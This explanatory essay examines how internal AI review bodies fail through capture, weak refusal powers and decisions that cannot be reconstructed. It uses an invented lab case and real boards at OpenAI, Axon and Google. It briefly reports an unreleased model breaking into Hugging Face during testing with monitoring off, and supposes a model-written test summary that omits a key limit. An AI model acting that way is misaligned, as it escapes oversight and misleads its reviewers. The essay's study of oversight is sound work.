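# How internal accountability bodies for AI fail: capture, shared responsibility and decisions that cannot be reconstructed

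## What an internal accountability body for AI does

An internal accountability body is a group inside an organisation, or attached to it, that can question and judge the organisation's decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). Many organisations that build or use AI have such a group. The decisions it examines can harm people outside the organisation. Examples include whether a company releases a new model, whether a hospital lets software rank its patients, and whether a bank keeps a scoring system running after customers complain.

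An internal accountability body should have people other than a system's builders review it, because the builders know the most about the system but usually also have the most to gain from its use. How much the review helps depends on details that organizations rarely include when they announce such a body, such as who sends it cases and what happens when its members say no.

### Actor and forum

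In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens complained that the concept of accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning that researchers can check against a real arrangement. Accountability in this sense is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. At a company about to release a model, the actor might be the team behind the release and the forum a review committee.

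Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens kept them, because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need never actually punish anyone. A veto counts as a consequence, and so does a penalty that another party imposes. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their own findings, so parliaments apply the pressure for them.

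A committee that lacks any one of these elements is at best an adviser. If the release team may choose what to disclose, the committee judges only the case the team wants to present. If the members cannot ask questions, they can only listen. If they never reach a conclusion, they can only discuss. And if their conclusion has no consequences for the team, not even a delay, the team can ignore it. Advice is useful, but a company that has only advisers has nobody its release team must satisfy.

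OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body. When OpenAI (2024) created it in May 2024, the committee could make recommendations to the full board of directors, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman left the committee in September and that it gained the authority to delay a launch, though it kept the same name.

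Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, but a release review happens before the release. He accepts, however, that a parliamentary committee may make ministers justify their position before they leave for a council meeting in Brussels, and may force them to change it if it is not convinced. A release review works in much the same way, because the team answers for training and testing it has already done and for a plan it has already made.

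It also matters who the actor is. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group sends recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision and can act without the group. A product team that needs a favourable recommendation may have good reason to treat the group as a forum. The chief executive has an adviser. For the chief executive the forum is the board of directors, which can reverse the decision. (OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

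Some arrangements may have no actor at all. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) apply Bovens's definition to AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement. They argue that accountability is sometimes impossible, not just difficult, because nobody in the arrangement can both justify the conduct and bear the consequences. From 15 papers and 27 interviews they derived 20 warning conditions, and they detected 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In the incident they examined, the agent operated under a human identity and nobody could identify the person running it. This is a single case, and they picked it because it was striking. A company deciding on a release is better placed because it can name an employee to answer for the decision, and an accountability body would do well to insist on that name before it starts.

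### The main kinds of body

The names of these bodies do not reliably indicate their powers. An ethics board typically advises directors or senior managers on principles and hard cases, and often includes some outsiders. An algorithm review board examines the individual systems that its organisation wants to build or use.

*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight of them described a board of this sort, mostly in health care and finance. Five of the eight boards could stop a system, and the three that could not included the only one at a technology company. The researchers chose their interviewees for variety, so these numbers show how much the boards differ but are weak evidence of how common each type is.

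A safety advisory group does similar work at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its members judge how dangerous a new model could be and whether its safeguards are sufficient, and recommend what to do. A committee of the board of directors sits above management and can draw on the board's legal authority over it. Directors can overrule a chief executive, but they see much less of the company than the chief executive does. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. The Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

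A controlling trust is even further from the daily work. It holds shares that let its trustees choose directors, so it influences any one decision only indirectly. In early October 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that under the filing, the trust would still elect most of the board, while the founders would hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters.

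Internal auditors, who are employed by the organisation, check afterwards whether everyone else followed the procedure. Because they do not approve releases, they are free to examine the people who do.

### One release decision in six steps

An invented case shows where such a body can fail. Larkfield, a frontier lab, has finished a coding agent called Tern and wants to offer it to all paying customers on 14 May. Tern is good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair it and people who attack it. Larkfield has a five-person review group.

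The case begins with referral, when the product team's plan goes to the group. This step should produce an open case with a precise question (may Larkfield release Tern to every paying customer on 14 May?) and one person who answers for the plan, here the head of product. Referral fails if the team bypasses the group, for example by describing Tern as an update to a model that the group approved last year, so that the group never hears of it. The risk of bypass depends on the body's rules for which cases it reviews. Some of the boards that Hadley and colleagues describe reviewed every model, while one board in health care reviewed what developers asked it to review. OpenAI's framework leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group, which at least keeps the product team from deciding whether its own product needs a review.

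Next the group needs a file of evidence its members can rely on, drawn from test results, descriptions of the safeguards and complaints from trial users. The file should also list what nobody tested. Larkfield's testers gave Tern 40 tasks that involve breaking into a well-defended practice network, and it solved four. Company policy requires extra safeguards before general release if a model solves ten or more, so the product team writes "below threshold" in its summary but leaves out that the testers stopped each attempt after an hour.

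This step fails when the reviewed party selects what goes in the file. That is one route to capture, a lasting shift in a body's judgements toward the interests of those it reviews, caused by their influence. One slanted summary does not amount to capture, but a group that has come to see every product through such summaries may be close to it. Capture can also happen through appointments, budgets and careers, which affect every step at once.

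In deliberation, the members ask questions about the file, get answers and give reasons. One member asks what happens if Tern gets a whole day per task. The testers run it again, and Tern solves eleven. Asking such questions is most of the group's job at Larkfield, and it takes expertise to think of them and time to wait for a reply. If the file had run to 300 pages and arrived the evening before the meeting, the members would probably have approved it and acted as a rubber stamp. A rubber stamp is a body that approves what it is shown without a real chance of detecting or stopping a bad proposal. Its meetings can be long and courteous, but they are unlikely to change the result.

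The body then approves the request, refuses it, approves it with conditions, or asks for more evidence. Larkfield's group refuses the general release and approves a limited one, to 200 customers whose identity the company has checked, with monitoring for attacks. The main risk at this step is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person is less answerable or makes less effort because many share the decision. For example, five people may approve a file, each assuming that one of the other four has read the network tests. Organisations also differ in how they reach decisions. Among the boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues, one decided by majority vote and one by unanimous vote, two sought consensus, and at another the co-chairs decided, which at least makes it clear whom to ask afterwards.

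Enforcement should turn the verdict into a change in what the company does. At Larkfield, the engineers who control the launch will not open Tern to everyone without the group's approval, and the monitoring has to be running on the first day. This step depends on the power to refuse, meaning the authority to stop or delay a decision rather than only advise on it. Without that power, the chief executive can launch on 14 May as planned, whatever the group concludes. Six of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed named enforcing responsibility as a challenge, and the problem was worst where the board could not stop a project.

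An override is a failure when nobody has to explain it. But a chief executive who overrules the group openly, gives reasons and has to defend them to the directors is still accountable, one level up.

The record comes last in the list, but people should write it from the first day and include everything from the earlier steps. It should allow reconstruction, which means establishing afterwards who decided what, on which evidence, for which reasons and with which system. A decision process is reviewable when its records let a later reviewer examine each stage.

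OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to documenting why it finds a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. Larkfield might write that its approval lapses if Tern solves more than 15 of the 40 tasks, which a later reviewer could test. If the minutes contain only "The group was satisfied with the safeguards", the reviewer will have nothing to test and will be unable to reconstruct the decision.

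If a language model wrote the summary of Tern's tests, the company may have kept the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. A reviewer who wants to know why the summary left out the one-hour limit will turn to that text. Its usefulness depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what actually produced the output, and the company can't establish that just by storing the full text.

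### Failure, honest error and sound approval

Three months after the limited release, one of the 200 customers uses Tern to break into a hospital supplier's computers. Newspapers will report that Larkfield's review group failed, and it may have. Failure here means that the review process had no real chance of catching the danger or of stopping it. That would be true if the members never opened the results of the second test, or if they opened them but knew the chief executive would ignore any objection.

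But the group may also have done its work and been wrong. The members may have studied the results, questioned the testers and concluded that the monitoring would catch an attack like this one, but the attacker used a method that none of them had any reason to expect. That would be an honest error, in which the process could have caught the problem but the people in it misjudged. The approval may even have been correct. The members may have rightly expected that such an attack was unlikely and that the other customers would repair many more flaws than one attacker could exploit, and the unlikely attack happened anyway.

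A single bad outcome is only some evidence of which of these happened. Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in ten is dangerous and that every dangerous proposal that gets through does harm. A rubber stamp stops none of them, so 10 proposals in 100 end in harm. A careful group with poor tests might stop half, which leaves 5 in 100. An accident is then only twice as likely under the rubber stamp, so someone who began at even odds should move to two to one in favor of the rubber stamp. If a careful group would have stopped nine dangerous proposals in ten, the same accident makes the odds ten to one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on what share of dangerous proposals a careful group would stop, which can't be learned from the accident itself.

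The absence of accidents is even weaker evidence. With the same figures, 95 proposals in 100 end without harm under the careful group that stops half, and 90 in 100 under the rubber stamp. Even so, one of the finance boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues measured its success by the lack of public failures. The choice is understandable, because prevention leaves little to count. For four of the eight boards, the interviewees either specified no measure or said that the organisation had not yet chosen one.

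Real cases are just as hard to judge from the outside. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The monitoring that might have raised an alarm was not running on that model, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities, as Constantin reported. An underestimate can be an honest error. OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, so some estimates will be too low even when everybody is careful. An underestimate can also be a failure if nobody had to defend it to someone with the authority to reject it.

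Refusals are no easier to interpret. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision shows that the company can stop a launch, but it could have come from a working review process or from a worried chief executive with no review process at all.

A more direct way to tell a careful group from a rubber stamp is to mix seeded cases, which are proposals with a known serious defect, in with real ones and measure whether reviewers notice. With enough seeded cases, it would be possible to measure the share of dangerous proposals that a group stops, which can't be worked out from accidents. For a decision already made, such as Tern's release, an investigator has to work from the record of what the members had in front of them, what they asked, and whether anyone would have listened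 to a no. If Larkfield kept no such record, even a group that did everything right cannot show that it did.

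## How a review body comes under the control of those it reviews

Suppose that over the two years after the Tern decision, Larkfield's review group approves everything the company sends it. An outsider cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether the product teams have captured the group, the products were safe, or the company has learned to withdraw bad proposals before the group sees them.

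### What counts as proof of capture

The study of capture began with government regulators, and much of it rested on thin evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law governing the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older the commission grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter records only what one interested observer expected.

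Under one definition, an industry has captured a regulator when it deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. To prove this, an investigator must define the public interest specifically enough that others could show the definition to be wrong. The investigator must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate actions were effective enough to explain an appreciable part of the shift. A motive does not prove capture, and neither does a benefit to the industry, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

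The same tests apply to a review group inside a company. Suppose that after Tern, Larkfield's group sets a written rule that testers must allow a full day for each break-in task. A year later it accepts one-hour tests for three products in a row. E-mails show that in between, the head of product had two members replaced with people known to think an hour was enough. That would be good evidence of capture. If the testers had instead shown that one-hour results reliably predict full-day results, accepting the shorter tests would be a sensible response to new information. And if the members had grown tired of waiting, the standard would have slipped without capture.

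Agreement with the reviewed party is especially easy to mistake for capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which spared the established stations some competition. Later writers commonly attributed the refusal to those stations' influence. But Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer study of the record found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including the listeners, had supported the decision.

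Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, which is hard to apply inside a company. The people under review often work beside the reviewers and may sway their judgement without meaning to, just by being persuasive and pleasant. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture, and they accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they think over-diagnosis is the more common mistake. For an internal body, it seems more useful to leave intent out of the definition and consider it mainly when assigning blame.

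Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose review at a company prevents harm worth 10 a year and costs 4 in salaries and delays. If capture destroys 3 of the benefit, the review still has a net value of 3. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. A loss of 7 would be strong capture, because the company would then be better off with no review at all or with a new body. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture of government agencies is rare. An internal body may reach that point sooner than its own accounts show, because directors and customers who trust its approval may drop their own checks.

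### Appointments and budgets

Whoever picks the members of a review body can change its decisions without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of all qualified experts would vote against a certain release. A panel of five drawn at random, deciding by majority, would reject it half the time. If the company screens candidates so that each appointee has a 30 per cent chance of voting no, the panel will reject the release only about 16 per cent of the time. Every member may be honest and well qualified, and an outsider who interviewed them one by one would find nothing wrong.

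There is some evidence from government that appointments matter this much. Gordon and Hafer, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, studied how the US mine safety agency responded to accidents. They found that political appointees measurably changed what the agency did, beyond any influence from the mining industry. This shows that an agency's conduct can change with the people at the top while its legal duties stay the same. It is not evidence of capture, since the appointees were not the industry's.

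A company can also remove reviewers without dismissing them. It can let a member's term run out, leave the seat empty, or close the body and open another. Even formal authority over executives does not fully protect reviewers, since most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 soon lost their seats.

A review body can have every formal power and still be limited by its budget. Testing Tern for an hour on each of 40 tasks takes 40 hours of machine time, and testing it for a day on each takes 960. If the computers belong to the product team, the group needs that team's goodwill to run the longer test. If the group's budget stays level while the company triples the number of products it releases, the group will examine a smaller share of them each year, even though it still has the right to examine them all. This is harder to notice than a budget cut the week after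 a refusal. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it is happening, because companies rarely publish what they spend on their review bodies.

### Careers and a shared outlook

Regulators sometimes later work for the companies they regulated. Carpenter and Moss mention a US telecommunications commissioner who was a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions, and just over a year later left for a vice-presidency at a regulated company. They treat this only as a reason for suspicion. Reviewers inside a company can have a similar incentive to please the people they review without changing employers, because they know that this year's head of product may decide next year's promotions.

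The influence can also be less deliberate. James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where regulators absorb an industry's worldview so thoroughly that they believe its agenda serves the public best. They may not notice that their views have changed. At a company whose staff believe that a careful lab has to stay ahead of careless ones, a reviewer can come to see delaying a launch as a safety risk. The reviewer may be right, which is partly why this kind of influence is so hard to diagnose.

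Interviews with people who do ethics work at technology companies give some idea of the pressures. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, in *Owning Ethics* (2019), studied employees responsible for ethics and found that their work took on the industry's faith in talented people's judgement and in technical solutions, and its belief that the market limits what a company can do. Ali, Christin and colleagues, in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), interviewed workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found their concerns hard to express in the numbers that managers used as targets. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues they had learned to work with. Raising problems carried considerable personal risk, which people from marginalised backgrounds felt most.

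Both studies rely on ethics workers' accounts of their own situation, and people whose advice has been ignored may overstate how good it was. Neither study measured whether a body's judgements shifted over time, so neither establishes capture in the strict sense. They are better evidence that people who object face negative consequences.

A small calculation shows what that cost can do. Suppose a reviewer objects to a product only if

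p × s × v > c

where p is the chance that the product will cause harm, s is the chance that the objection succeeds, v is the value the reviewer places on preventing the harm, and c is the personal cost of objecting, such as a lost promotion. Let v be 10 and c be 1. If half of all objections succeed, s is 0.5, and the reviewer objects whenever p is above 0.2. If only one objection in ten succeeds, s is 0.1, and p would have to be above 1. No probability is above 1, so the reviewer never objects, even to a product that is certain to do harm.

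To silence the same reviewer by intimidation, with s (the chance that an objection succeeds) still at 0.5, the company would have to raise the personal harm from objecting from 1 to 5. It could get the same effect without threatening anyone by ignoring four-fifths of the objections that used to succeed. As the other members see objections fail, they conclude that objecting is pointless and object less, until the minutes show complete agreement.

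Threats matter. CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* that researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 argued that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, while the company defended the dismissals. A shared outlook instead lowers p, the probability the reviewer gives a danger. A reviewer who has adopted the product team's confidence may put that probability at 0.1 when an outsider would put it at 0.4, and will then stay silent with a clear conscience, even where half of all objections succeed.

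The formula leaves out people who object on principle, or who want an objection on file in case of trouble later. They value objecting whatever the outcome, and if that value outweighs the drawbacks, they will object even with no hope of success.

### Control of the evidence

A review body can have independent members, ample funding and no fear of reprisal, and still approve a dangerous product because the product team chose which evidence the body saw. Suppose a model would exceed the company's danger threshold in 70 per cent of the reasonable ways to test it, and the product team runs five different tests. If the results are independent, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one falls below the threshold, and the team can submit only that result without saying anything false. The review body will then probably approve the model, although it would usually have found most of the results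 above the threshold if it had seen all five.

Dependence on the reviewed party's information does not by itself show capture. Moss and Carpenter describe Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of very complex industries often cannot get the information they need from anyone but the industry. Their decisions may then favour the industry even though they are pursuing the public interest as well as they can. Relying on the industry may also be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. A frontier lab is in a similar position, because the people who trained a model usually know the most about its weaknesses. This dependence is most dangerous when the review body can't tell what the file leaves out and cannot run a test that the product team would rather not run.

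### Symbolic offices, Google's council and Axon's board

Capturing a review body takes effort, and a company has little reason to make that effort if it can ignore the body. Some companies advertise an ethics office as a way of keeping their conduct ethical, but the office is symbolic and changes nothing they do. Its members may be sincere and their advice excellent, but their position in the organisation doesn't require anyone to respond to them.

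*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) attributes a department's power to three conditions. The department copes with some uncertainty that worries the rest of the organisation, others can't easily do its job, and the organisation would soon be in difficulty if the department's work stopped. An ethics office can meet these conditions if customers demand ethical review, a law requires it, or people the company can't do without insist on it, but without such pressure the company could close the office with no disruption.

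An investigator can check much of this from the outside by finding out whether any project needs the office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it, and whether other departments did as the office asked. Even a symbolic office may do a little good, for example by prompting a researcher to think about a consequence they would otherwise have missed.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is the best-known example. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced its eight members on 26 March 2019, including a philosopher of digital ethics, a behavioural economist, a former US deputy secretary of state and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as facial recognition. MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI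 council to head off controversy* (2019) called the council an independent body that would review the company's AI practices. But the members were unpaid, and Google's development teams were free to ignore their recommendations.

Critics inside and outside Google objected to the choice of members, and the company ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note at the top of the original blog post, Google wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

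Google's council was not captured. It closed under pressure from protesters, not from the teams whose work it was meant to discuss, and it left no judgements that could have shifted. The council was still weak. Google had chosen every member and could close it by editing a web page, and there is no sign that closing it delayed any product.

The board at Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, is a more instructive case, because it had worked for about four years with some success. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading Axon to keep facial recognition off its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, which police would have used only where they might otherwise fire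 a gun. The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places, together with surveillance cameras. Its ethics board had discussed Taser drones for more than a year but had never considered them as an answer to mass shootings. Barry Friedman, the former chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the twelve members resigned within days.

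Axon paused the project. Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022). In a statement carried by the trade magazine Government Fleet, he also admitted that the company had moved quickly, and called the school drone "an idea, not a product".

The Axon case is close to the opposite of capture, because the board voted against the trial its sponsor wanted and then resigned in public. Its problem was weakness. It could only advise, and when Axon broke its promise to consult the board, the members could not enforce it. In terms of the formula, their chance of success had become very small, but most of them had careers elsewhere and saw some value in resigning publicly for its own sake. The resignations helped to stop the project for a time, but they also let Axon choose the next members.

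The council that succeeded Axon's original board deserves more suspicion than the board did. Axon set up the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022 to advise on "a limited number of products per year". Axon describes the council as independent, but an Axon executive vice-president leads it. When The Markup looked into it a year later, the company would not make members available for interviews, and its website carried neither the council's reports nor its operating principles. Axon was still exploring Taser drones at the time and did not directly answer whether it had consulted the council about them. Axon has ample opportunity to influence the council through appointments, but proving capture would require comparing the council's advice with what the old board recommended on the same products.

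Axon has also gone back to facial recognition. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported in the Daily Herald that a trial had begun in Edmonton, Canada, and that Friedman thought Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting. Smith called the trial early field research. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that the technology had not been ready for responsible use in 2019. Facial recognition may well have improved a good deal in six years, so the reversal alone doesn't show that Axon's standards fell, but it does show that the old board's biggest success depended on the company's continued support.

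### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's job was to assess whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them. The report drew attention partly because it came a few weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI denied a Financial Times report that it had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic model risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, first repeated the newspaper's account, then added the company's reply a day later and conceded that a reply should have been sought before publication. A spokesperson said the team still existed, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement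 all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The dispute is over whether that arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team.

Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that OpenAI had broken up the team early in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. In July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was reported to be leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, and Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that one executive would now be in charge of both research and safety. An executive with both jobs is responsible for getting new models built and also has authority over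 the people who may find reasons to hold those models back.

None of this proves capture. The Preparedness team mostly supplied evidence for decisions that others made, so the change affects control of the evidence and may have made that control easier to abuse. Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of a model's risks. That would matter if a model's risks in two areas were tolerable separately but not together, unless Jain or somebody else considered the results together. To show capture, an investigator would need risk assessments from before and after July, evidence that comparable results are now judged more leniently, and evidence that people who wanted faster launches caused that leniency. OpenAI has not published anything that would allow this comparison.

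Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defending the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Integration can help, because reviewers who work beside the engineers know which tests a model is likely to fail and hear about problems months before a file reaches any committee. At Larkfield, a security specialist who joined the Tern team in January could have had identity checks built into the product from the start, whereas a reviewer who saw the finished product in May could only delay it or limit who got it. Companies also seem to trust insiders with authority more readily. IMD's *How organizations navigate AI ethics* (2023) reports that they hesitate to give a veto to a board made up largely of outsiders, and that considerably more of them have set up internal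 committees.

The earlier formula shows the advantage and the drawback of placing a specialist inside a product team. Suppose half of an embedded specialist's objections succeed, because they come early, but the specialist loses 2 each time by annoying people they must keep working with. With v at 10, this specialist objects when p is above 0.4. A reviewer from outside the team succeeds only one time in ten but loses just 0.2 by trying, and so objects when p is above 0.2. When p is 0.6, the embedded specialist is far more useful, because half of those objections will change the product. When p is 0.3, only the outside reviewer objects. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a company should want both kinds of reviewer. The software company SAP has both an external advisory board that reviews high-risk uses of AI and an internal committee that works closely with it. Integration of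 the kind Brockman describes is easiest to defend if specialists inside the product teams advise on a model and people whose careers do not depend on those teams decide whether to release it.

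## Rules that protect independence and the power to refuse

A company that wants people outside the product teams to decide on releases has to protect their positions, funding and access to evidence, because they can be pressured through any of the three. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out many of the choices a company faces, but it draws on a handful of existing boards and does not measure which designs reduce risk. Nearly every protection has a drawback, which helps explain why companies so often choose weaker ones.

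### Appointment, removal and pay

A company will find it harder to fill a body with friendly people if the body elects its own new members, as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do, for one-year terms. But then nobody outside can correct the body if its members keep choosing people who think as they do. Somebody also has to pick the first members, and Anthropic's founders helped to choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, thinks this could help to preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

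Rules on removal matter as much. If Larkfield could dismiss a reviewer only for misconduct, the head of product could not replace two members for insisting on full-day tests. But the same rule would protect a reviewer who never opens the file, since laziness seldom counts as misconduct. Fixed terms limit the damage in both cases. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms that can be renewed at most twice.

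Meta also pays for that board through a trust that it funds several years ahead, so it cannot cut the budget right after an unwelcome ruling. But a sum fixed in advance may be too small if the work grows substantially. Members' pay involves a similar trade-off. Axon paid the members of its old ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting, and most of them could presumably afford to lose that money when they resigned. A full-time salary would have bought far more of their attention, but they would have had more to lose by resigning.

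### What the body may see, and internal audit

Part-time directors rely on what managers tell them. Schuett and colleagues argue that the directors therefore need an independent ally inside the company, and that internal audit can be that ally.

Internal auditors are employees, so their independence depends on whom they report to. The head of internal audit usually reports findings directly to a committee of the board, which also approves the auditor's appointment, dismissal and budget. Findings about a product team then reach the directors without first passing through the managers responsible for it. An executive may still handle the auditor's office space and expenses.

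Larkfield's auditor would check whether every test result reached the review group, whether the engineers blocked the general launch, and whether the monitoring ran from the first day. The auditor would not judge whether Tern is safe. If the product team ran five tests and submitted only the most favorable one, an auditor with access to the testing computers could find the other four. A review group that meets twice a month would struggle to do this itself.

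Auditors mostly compare conduct with a rule, though, so they can miss flaws in the rule. If Larkfield's policy permits one-hour tests, the auditor can truthfully report that everyone complied. An ethics board could examine the policy itself, but Schuett and colleagues doubt that most of its members would have the skills or the time. They expect a board to add little where a company already has internal audit, and warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board.

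Wide access to evidence makes leaks more likely, and a leaked file on how Tern breaks into networks would be useful to an attacker. Larkfield could let members read such files only on its premises. That would protect the files but make it harder for members to study them properly or ask an outside expert about them.

### Refusal, overruling and publication

A company that gives a body the power to refuse may lose a launch, but it risks very little by asking for advice. A power to delay falls between the two. Schuett and colleagues mention that an ethics board could have a veto or a power to delay. At Larkfield a short delay would have been enough, because the group only needed time for the testers to run Tern again.

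Whether the power holds in a dispute depends partly on its legal form. If a company breaks a contractual promise to obey a review body, a court may award only compensation, which might be small if the body has lost no money. Powers written into the company's charter or attached to a special class of shares are usually easier to enforce, but they are also harder to change, even if they turn out to be badly designed.

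Somebody should be able to overrule the accountability body, or its mistakes will stand. But whoever holds this power becomes the person to lobby. A company can make overruling less tempting by requiring the executive who does it to give the directors written reasons.

Publishing the body's advice can partly replace the power to refuse, since a company that ignores public advice has to answer questions about it. But publication may make members write more guardedly, and it can reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Publishing a yearly count of refusals, delays and overrides would avoid most of these problems and give outsiders much better evidence than a list of the members' names and qualifications.

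### A release at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendation on a model to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can intervene in that decision.

OpenAI described the committee's authority in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which it signed so that the state would not object to its restructuring. The restructuring turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Under the memorandum, the committee can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model stays within the company's own risk thresholds. A committee with this power at Larkfield could refuse Tern at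 nine solved tasks, although company policy sets the limit at ten. When the committee or the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the nonprofit and the company. This could be considerably stronger than a power to halt, because a model could not be released until the committee approved it, even if the committee did nothing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose September update came from staff of two advocacy groups, notes that OpenAI has not published the contract or defined "safety and security". Outsiders therefore cannot tell which releases need approval.

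The best evidence that the committee uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data before "final review" had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The phrase "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models before launch, which is more than outsiders know about most internal bodies.

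But the testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, leaves out when the delays happened and why. Two formal requests are also hard to interpret without knowing how many models the committee reviewed. The absence of pushback is a good sign about relations inside the company, but it leaves us unable to tell from these cases what would happen if a determined chief executive refused to wait.

If Altman launched a model against the committee's wishes, the nonprofit could sue for breach of contract. Its stronger remedy is to remove the company's directors, whom its board alone appoints. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so if the company's directors backed Altman, most of the nonprofit's directors would have to remove themselves from the company's board. The attorney general is a more independent check. The nonprofit must notify that office before making any material change to the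 committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes over the memorandum.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware tried to reduce the overlap between the boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board, with a right to attend the company's board meetings and receive its papers. A second nonprofit director had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, a condition that also appears in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain could still name only Kolter as a director who sat on the nonprofit's board alone. It added that the two directors who had joined both boards in July ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and attends the company's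 board only as a non-voting observer.

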